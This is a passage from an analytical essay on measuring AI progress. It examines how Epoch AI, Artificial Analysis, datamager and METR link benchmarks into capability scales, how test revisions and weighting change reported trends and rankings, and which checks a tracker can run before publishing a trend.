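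Comparing the scale with METR's time horizons was a stronger test, because the time horizons come from a separate set of tasks. The researchers fitted a line to about 60% of the models that had time horizons and tested it on the rest. Capability on the scale explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with 75% for GPQA scores alone and a median of 62% across 18 individual benchmarks. FrontierMath scores explained 97%, but for only about ten models.

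With a long series, researchers can study questions that no single benchmark covers. For example, the paper estimates that the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability falls about sixfold each year. This estimate relies on three families of Llama models, and the plausible range across them runs from no reduction to a fiftyfold one. The method can also detect changes of pace, such as the one reported in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, but in simulations with no acceleration, it falsely detected acceleration 38% of the time on average.

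Another weakness of using whole-benchmark scores is that splitting MMLU into two halves and entering them separately would roughly double its weight without adding any data. Fitting individual questions would prevent this, but many benchmarks have only overall scores available, so the researchers used those to cover more benchmarks.

### Artificial Analysis's two indices

The scale of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index changes whenever the firm changes the tests. The top score was 69 in August 2025 and 61 a year later, although the leading models had improved. Version 5 made comparisons over long periods even harder because the firm re-scored only the newest models. For that reason, Globaia, which publishes a chart of the AI race since 2023, stopped using the index in November 2026 and switched to Epoch AI's.

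Artificial Analysis launched the Progress Index, which tracks models over time on "one continuous scale", on the same day as version 5 of its Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes the Progress Index as an item response theory estimate of general capability across the firm's evaluations. IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that it covers major language models released since November 2022 and draws on Epoch AI's method.

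The firm uses the Progress Index for most of its charts over time and the Intelligence Index to compare current models. This lets it change the Intelligence Index as often as it likes without breaking the historical series. It also runs the tests itself, under the same conditions for every model, which avoids two problems that Epoch AI has with outside data: some developers publish only their best results, and scores come from different setups.

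The tracker still has to account for its own changes. When it replaced Terminal-Bench Hard with Terminal-Bench 2.1, it raised the number of steps a model could take from 100 to 250 and removed a limit on the amount of text. In August 2026, it changed the models that grade three other tests. Unless the tracker reruns or regrades the older models, a linked scale should treat each changed version as a new benchmark with its own difficulty, so that a more generous setup isn't mistaken for progress.

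The firm also charts the cost of reaching given levels of the Progress Index. Zhu's result suggests that these charts would be more robust if they used thresholds such as "at least as capable as GPT-5" instead of a fixed number of index points. Such thresholds depend only on the order of the models, while a number of points also depends on the distances between them.

### A scale with frozen history

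datamager's August 2026 rebuild of the Artificial Analysis index, which predates the Progress Index, is also a linked scale. The firm no longer shows its old leaderboards, so datamager recovered them from the Internet Archive and replayed four periods of the index in order. The scale sets OpenAI's o1 at 1,200. GPT-4 Turbo is at 530, GPT-5 at 1,571 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the leader at the time, at 1,900.

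Epoch AI refits its whole index when new data arrive, so a model's value can change even if its own results haven't. In contrast, datamager never changes the published values on its scale. It calibrates new tests against the models already on the scale, then uses those tests to place new models. When datamager remeasured older models with a newer set of tests, their values stayed within 1%. The same change of tests had moved the Intelligence Index's published scores by about 30% on average.

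Freezing makes old charts easy to cite, but it also preserves mistakes. If a model is rated too highly because the only hard test available happened to suit it, that error becomes part of the calibration of every later test. Small errors can also add up. A 1% error at the top of the scale is 19 points, so five revisions with errors of that size in the same direction would add 95 points. That is two to four months of progress at the rates datamager uses for projections, 302 and 519 points a year. A refit can correct such errors when better data arrive. A tracker could get most of the benefits of both methods by refitting its main series and archiving a dated copy of each earlier version.

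#### The upkeep rules

A linked scale lasts only if new tests are added before the old ones saturate, and datamager's retirement rules are meant to ensure this. Replacing a test six months before it is likely to saturate gives a tracker time to collect results on both tests while the old one still separates the leading models. If the tracker waits for saturation, the newest models with scores on both tests will all be near the old test's ceiling, where the link fails.

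The rules also call for three tests that are too hard for the best model. With only one hard test, a high score could reflect either general capability or skill at that kind of task.

The rule that no test may supply more than 40% of the measurement is harder to apply, because a test's influence changes as models improve. One way to calculate that influence is to compare how precisely each test measures the capability of the leading model, where precision is one divided by the squared error. In an index made up of ARC-AGI and WeirdML, ARC-AGI would supply 87% of the information about a model at 145.4 but 43% at 165, even if the tests' weights stayed the same. With two tests, one always supplies at least half, so the rule requires at least three informative tests.

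Even version 5 of Artificial Analysis's index seems to have too few hard tests. If "harder than the best model" means a best score below 50%, as in Epoch AI's formula, only two of its seven tests with simple percentage scores qualified at launch. The best scores were 46% on FrontierCode 2.0, a set of real coding tasks, and 33% on GDP.pdf, which tests reasoning over long professional documents. The best scores on the other five ranged from 63% to 78%. The two remaining tests in the index use other measures.

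### How far to trust a linked scale

#### One number for many abilities

Models don't improve equally at everything. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicted, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. They also cite Greg Burnham's finding that two factors explain most of the variation in benchmark scores. One is close to general capability, and the other, which he calls "Claudiness", is a mix of strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics.

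Specialisation can distort the links between benchmarks. Suppose a new coding benchmark is linked only through one developer's models, which are five index points better at coding than at other tasks. The fit will put the benchmark's difficulty about five points too low. If the placement of another developer's model depends on that benchmark, the model will look about five points weaker than it is, a gap equivalent to four months of progress. Using shared models from several developers reduces this risk.

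An alternative to a single scale is to use separate scales for different abilities. Epoch AI publishes indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity alongside its general one. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* reports consistent progress on every dimension it could observe, with almost entirely linear trends. Because the abilities have risen together, this supports using one number for long-term trends. It gives less support for using one number to rank models released in the same month, which may differ more in specialisation than in general capability.

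#### Arbitrary units

Anchoring the scale at 130 and 150 makes its numbers convenient but doesn't ensure that equal distances represent equal gains in capability, which is Lewis's objection. The distances depend on the assumed S-shaped curve and the choice of benchmarks, and Zhu's audit shows that changing the benchmarks can change them a lot. The order of models is therefore more reliable than the distances between them, so claims about the pace of progress need more checking than claims about which model is ahead.

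#### Selective reporting

Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may publish only flattering results. Suppose a developer runs eight benchmarks, each of which estimates the model's index score with a typical error of five points, and publishes the four most favourable results. The average of those four would be about 3.6 points too high, equivalent to three months of progress. Adding more results chosen in the same way would not remove the bias.

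Epoch AI reduces the problem by running its own tests and collecting scores from independent leaderboards, which publish both good and bad results. This doesn't help if developers train their models to do well on particular benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, its index may understate how far open-weight models are behind the leading closed models.

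#### Too few hard tests

Readers care most about the top of the scale, which has the least data. Epoch AI placed Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, at 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. The interval extends almost twice as far above the estimate as below it. The 18-dimension study has no questions above difficulty level 5, so its estimates for the most capable models are also less certain.

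Adding a very hard benchmark doesn't solve the problem immediately. If every model scores around 2%, the benchmark's difficulty could be 18.5 points above the models if its slope matches ARC-AGI's, or 49 points if it matches WeirdML's. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. A model that starts to do well on such a benchmark may look more capable than it is until further results correct the estimate.

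Tests with a wide range of task difficulty make better links. A model 20 index points below a benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 1.5% if the benchmark has ARC-AGI's slope and 17% if it has WeirdML's shallower slope. At 20 points above, the expected scores are 98.5% and 83%. A benchmark with WeirdML's slope therefore gives usable results over at least 40 index points, or nearly three years of progress at the recent pace. A tracker can use a few such benchmarks to keep the scale consistent, and replace the steeper ones, which measure more precisely, as they saturate.

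## Measuring how the rules change the reported trend

Suppose a tracker has results from two tests at three dates. The best model scores 90%, 95% and 97% on test A, and 20%, 35% and 55% on test B. The table shows the gains, in points, that the tracker would report under six rules.

| Rule | First to second date | Second to third date |
|---|---|---|
| Test A only | 5 | 2 |
| Test B only | 15 | 20 |
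| Average of both tests | 10 | 11 |
| Average, with scores capped at 95% | 10 | 10 |
| Switch from A to B at the second date | −55 | 20 |
| Follow A to the second date, then add B's gains | 5 | 20 |

Every row describes the same models, but depending on the rule, reported progress slows by more than half, holds steady, speeds up fourfold or starts with a drop from 90 to 35. Converting the scores to log odds removes some of the differences between the rules. Test A then gains 0.75 followed by 0.53, and test B gains 0.77 followed by 0.82, so the rule in the last row gives gains of 0.75 and 0.82 instead of 5 and 20. However, progress still slows on test A but not on test B.

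### Scores and rankings at Artificial Analysis

When version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index came out in January 2026, the top score fell from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*. A chart joining the two versions would show the leading models suddenly losing almost a third of their score.

Readers can easily recognise a drop of that size as a change of scale, but a change in the ranking is harder to interpret. Artificial Analysis revised the index twice in September 2026, just after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and again in October. The table compares GPT-6 Astra with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 under each version. For version 5.0, Artificial Analysis gave the third-placed model a score of 55, so Fable 5.1 scored at most 55.

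| Version | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | 61 | 66 | −5 |
| 4.2 | 55 | 57 | −2 |
| 4.3 | 53 | 53 | 0 |
| 5.0 | 57 | at most 55 | at least 2 |

The timing of the September revisions raised suspicions that Artificial Analysis had changed its index to favour GPT-6 Astra. The firm's chief executive replied that saturated tests had been hiding real differences between models.

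Removing saturated tests can't explain why Fable 5.1's lead shrank from 5 points to 2. If two models tie on a test with weight *w*, the gap between their index values is (1 − *w*) times the gap on the other tests, so removing the tied test widens the lead. GPQA Diamond, which version 4.2 dropped as saturated, had a weight of 6%. If the models tied on it, removing it alone would have widened Fable 5.1's lead from 5 points to 5.3. Most of the change must therefore have come from new tests and new weights.

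The chief executive may still be right in a broader sense, because harder tests can reveal strengths that the old ones could not. But that claim needs evidence that the new tests measure something important. The October revision is some evidence against favouritism, since it put an Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, in first place. The firm held back updates during a run of major releases, which would explain why several changes came together. But the delay also meant that the firm could see how the leading models performed before it settled the new weights.

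A small change in weighting could change the leader in version 5.0, although we can't infer anyone's motives from the scores alone. Six models each lead at least one of the nine tests, and Opus 5.5 is only one point ahead of GPT-6 Astra overall. Opus 5.5 leads Astra 46% to 42% on FrontierCode 2.0 but trails it 59% to 63% on Terminal-Bench-Science, so moving 12.5 percentage points of weight from the first test to the second would erase its overall lead.

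### Why the open-weight gap grew from 3 points to 12

Version 5.0 also showed a wider gap between the leading model and the best open-weight model, which anyone can download. The gap was 3 points in version 4.3. In version 5.0, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, 12 points behind Opus 5.5. The revision added both harder tests and more private ones, so either change could have widened the gap.

Each test's contribution to the 12 points is its weight multiplied by the gap between the two models' scores on that test.

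| Test | Weight | Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 46% | at most 28% | at least 2.7 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 |
| The other five tests | 50% | | | about 1 |

The four tests in the upper rows are new or heavily revised and account for about 11 of the 12 points. The other five carried over from version 4.3 with little or no change. Kimi K3.1 Pro trails by about 2 points on average across those five, though it has the best score of any model on one of them, Terminal-Bench 4.0.

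The average gap is about 17 points on FrontierCode 2.0 and the CritPt subset, which Artificial Analysis describes as private. It is about 27 points on Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond (a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam), neither of which Artificial Analysis describes as private. If privacy were the main cause, the gap should be widest on private tests, so privacy can't be the whole explanation. But these figures don't show that preparation is unimportant, because a new public test is almost as hard to prepare for as a private one.

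Difficulty doesn't explain the pattern well either. The best scores are 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 68% on HLE-Diamond, but Kimi K3.1 Pro leads on the first and trails by 31 points on the second. The two tests require different skills, and half of HLE-Diamond's questions are knowledge questions.

Part of the widening also comes from the new version spreading scores further apart. Users can choose how much effort a model puts into an answer. Between versions 4.3 and 5.0, the score difference between the lowest and highest effort settings grew from 10 to 20 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 20 to 29 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. If the new version widened every gap by a similar factor, the open-weight gap would have grown from 3 points to between 4 and 6. The rest of the widening would come from the skills that the new tests require, or from how well developers had prepared for the old tests.

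To separate the effects of privacy and difficulty, a tracker could write one set of questions and randomly divide it into a public half and a private half. The halves would be equally hard, so any difference between them would come from privacy. For example, if an open-weight model trailed a closed one by 10 points on the public half and 18 on the private half, the effect of privacy would be 8 points. To measure the effect of difficulty, the tracker could compare easy and hard questions within the private half, as rated by humans. Artificial Analysis already has material for the first comparison. It published a sample of its factual-knowledge test, AA-Omniscience, and calibrated the sample to give the same results as the private questions.

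Stricter grading can also lower scores without making the tasks harder. FrontierCode 2.0 counts a solution only if a project's maintainer would accept it. METR's *Notes* page reports that maintainers would reject roughly half of the solutions by recent AI agents that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Switching from passing tests to maintainer acceptance could therefore roughly halve a model's score for the same solutions.

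The definition of an open-weight model matters even more than the revision. Kimi K3.1 Pro's developer had announced the release of its weights but had not yet made them available. The best model that people could already download scored 32, which was 26 points behind the leader.

### METR's revision of January 2026

METR changed its task suite in January 2026, which affected its estimate of the pace of progress. It added 73 tasks and removed 15, bringing the total from 170 to 228, and edited 53 tasks or their time estimates. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the rest.

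The longer tasks made estimates for the best models more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. The estimates also changed.

| Model | Old time horizon (minutes) | New time horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
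| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Only one of these new values, for the later GPT-4, lies outside the old 95% interval. But together the changes make the trend steeper, because the older models' values fell and the newer models' values rose. Opus 4.5's horizon was 5.1 doublings longer than the later GPT-4's on the old suite and 6.5 doublings longer on the new one.

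The estimated doubling time depends on the suite and on the year in which the trend starts.

| Models included | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The figures in the first row agree partly because both trends use the same old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR didn't rerun. For models since 2023, the doubling time became 21% shorter, so the growth rate became 26% higher. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

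*METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post, cites the update as confirmation that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold in the original estimate. The old suite already implied tenfold growth for models since 2024. Choosing a later start shortens the doubling time from 196 days to 109, which adds 1.5 doublings a year. Changing the suite shortens it further to 89 days, which adds another 0.8. The later start therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the apparent increase.

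METR also replaced the software that runs its tests. It ran three models on both suites with both sets of software, so the effects of the two changes can be separated. The table gives the resulting time horizons in minutes.

| Model | Old tasks, old software | Old tasks, new software | New tasks, old software | New tasks, new software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
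| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

For o3, the new tasks raised the horizon by 23% on the old software and by 53% on the new. The new software lowered it by 17% on the old tasks but hardly changed it on the new ones. Some of these differences are noise. The effect of each change depended on whether the other had been made, so a tracker that changes two things at once should run all four combinations of old and new on at least a few models.

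### Whether the acceleration since 2024 is an artefact

Epoch AI found an acceleration since 2024 in its own index, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. If changing the tests can make a trend steeper, it might also explain this acceleration.

Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure and judged them by how well they predicted later results. Across these three measures, a pair of straight lines worked best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. To check whether one unusual model was responsible, Epoch AI left out single results, or a tenth of a series at a time, and saw whether the best-fitting curve changed. It also repeated the analysis using a method that stops frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

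These checks protect against unusual models but not unusual tests, because every test stayed in its index. Epoch AI acknowledges that the three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically. This lets developers train models on such tasks by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. If benchmark makers added more of these tasks just as reasoning models learned to do them, all three measures would overstate overall AI progress.

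#### Evidence from individual developers

A change in the tests should affect every developer whose models are tested. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), nostalgebraist finds that progress on Epoch AI's index instead sped up at different times for different developers. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's pace also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. A fault in the index that began in 2024 would therefore have had to leave Anthropic, one of the two leading developers, unaffected for more than a year.

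The fault could instead appear at a certain level of capability, where models move from older tests to newer ones that separate them more sharply. But Anthropic's models passed through much the same range as OpenAI's. On Anthropic's version of the index, Anthropic's models rose from 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 140 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while OpenAI's rose from 127 for GPT-4o to 142.5 for o1. The difference in timing therefore favours a real change in how developers trained their models, though it doesn't rule out that the newer tests happened to suit OpenAI's early reasoning models.

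The choice of tests does affect estimates of the more recent acceleration. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that Anthropic's index and Epoch AI's differ. The post's best guess at the reason is that Anthropic's contains more coding and agent tasks while Epoch AI's depends more on advanced mathematics, but no one had given a clear explanation.

The reported trend also depends on which models are included. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adding Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with different groups of models and found that a single jump when Anthropic introduced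 its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fitted the data well. All these versions show an acceleration, but they differ in how much of it was a one-time gain.

#### Pretraining loss

Another way to test for an artefact is to use a measure without a 100% ceiling, such as pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Lower values are better. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of e^−0.99, or 37%, and a loss of 0.76 corresponds to 47%.

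OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported these values in November 2026 for the company's models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI had measured every model on the same held-out sample of its own code, so a change of tests could not have produced the trend. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model with a loss of about 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics.

Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) fits two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from 4 to 10.

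This is strong evidence of faster pretraining progress at OpenAI in 2026, but it doesn't confirm the acceleration of 2024. Loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while the capability indices sped up. Loss then broke from its trend in 2026, but Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's capability index shows a matching break.

The two kinds of measure disagree because loss misses much of what makes reasoning models better. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures he published for OpenAI's models, with capability measured on Anthropic's version of the index.

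| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 22 points in capability but only 0.002 in loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but is well behind o3 in capability. We would therefore expect a flat loss curve in 2024 if reinforcement learning produced the acceleration, but we would also expect one if the acceleration came from the choice of benchmarks, so we can't use loss to tell which explanation is right.

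According to Techkoll, METR researchers suggest that the 2026 break is missing from the capability indices because models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long written reasoning. Progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores when loss is flat, and slower progress can offset the gains from a rapid fall in loss.

Loss has a floor above zero because some text is unpredictable, and nobody knows where that floor is. As models approach it, progress will look slower than it is. This could hide a real acceleration, but it couldn't make progress appear to accelerate when it hadn't.

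A change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens could have exaggerated the break. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* warns that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. If each new token held 5% more text, an equally good model's loss per token would be about 5% higher, or 0.045 higher at a loss of 0.9. That would offset two years of progress at the pre-2026 pace and make the earlier line too flat. The post also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, which it calls possible but doubtful.

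Models evaluated on the same test set may also have been trained on different data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared models trained on different data using ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of loss on a fixed dataset, and accepted more noise. OpenAI's test set consists of code, so a model trained on more code could score better on it without improving as much at other tasks.

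Even if the break is real, the faster decline may not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the delayed improvements then arrived together. At the fitted rates, loss fell by about 0.04 in the two years before February 2026 and by 0.12 in the nine months after. Averaged over the whole period, that is about 0.06 a year, well below the rate of 0.156 a year after February 2026. OpenAI similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only in small part to automation. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling in earlier years.

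#### Results from everyday work

A developer can also measure success on the tasks its staff assign. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents' success on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, and both rates are still far from any ceiling.

We can roughly compare these results with METR's time horizons by drawing a line in log odds through the two task lengths, though this means extending the line to tasks shorter than those in the data. The line crosses 50% at about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October, which gives a doubling time of about five months. That is shorter than METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days but longer than the 89 days since 2024. Naam reaches a similar conclusion from the 80% horizon, which grew much more slowly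 at OpenAI between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. The series begins in 2026, so it can't show whether progress sped up in 2024, but it suggests that trends from tidy, automatically graded tasks overstate the pace in ordinary work.

On balance, progress did accelerate when developers introduced reasoning models. The acceleration appears on both of METR's suites, and its timing differs between developers. Its size is much less certain, and the evidence for it outside mathematics and programming is weak.

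### Checks to run before publishing a trend

Recalculating the trend under other reasonable rules shows how much a tracker's rules affect it. Most of these checks use existing scores, so they take almost no extra work.

1. **Leave out each test.** If the whole index shows a gap *G*, and a test with weight *w* shows a gap *g*, the gap without that test is (*G* − *wg*) / (1 − *w*). The same formula works for gains over time.
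2. **Leave out whole groups of tests.** Remove all the coding tests, all the tests added in the latest revision, or all those released since a given year. Dropping one coding test from an index with five others will change little, even if the trend depends on coding.
3. **Use a frozen set.** Choose tests that the old and new versions share and on which the leading models are not near the ceiling. Calculate the whole trend from those alone, with fixed weights.
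4. **Try other caps and scales.** Calculate the trend with a lower cap, a higher cap and no cap, and in both accuracy and log odds. If a slowdown appears only under one cap, the cap probably caused it.
5. **Change the models and the start date.** Repeat the calculation for each developer separately, for public models only, and from at least two starting years.
6. **Vary errors that grow with difficulty.** ErnestScribbler found that uniform errors in task lengths could move METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but identified an uneven one that could also change the doubling time: METR may have timed stronger people on the harder tasks.

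The open-weight gap in version 5.0 of the Artificial Analysis index shows why the first two checks belong together.

| Tests left out | Gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|
| None | 12 points |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 9.7 |
| HLE-Diamond | 9.9 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | at most 10.9 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 11.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | at least 13.3 |
| All four new or heavily revised tests | about 2 |

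The wider gap depends on accepting the four new or revised tests as a group. Removing all four reduces the gap to about 2 points, close to the 3 points in version 4.3, while removing any one of the first five tests leaves a gap of about 10 points or more. The wider gap may well be the more accurate one.

The checks can also show that the data don't support a conclusion about whether the pace of progress changed. In the example with tests A and B, the average score rose 1.1 times as much in the second period as in the first. The ratio is 1.3 without test A and 0.4 without test B. When scores are converted to log odds, the ratio for the average of both tests is 0.9. A tracker with these results should report that models improved in both periods, but that the results don't show whether the pace changed.

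A tracker that publishes the old and new versions of its index side by side should include each test's score and weight, and keep calculating both versions until several new models have results under each. Readers can then see how much of a change comes from the models, and a developer whose model drops in the ranking can check why.
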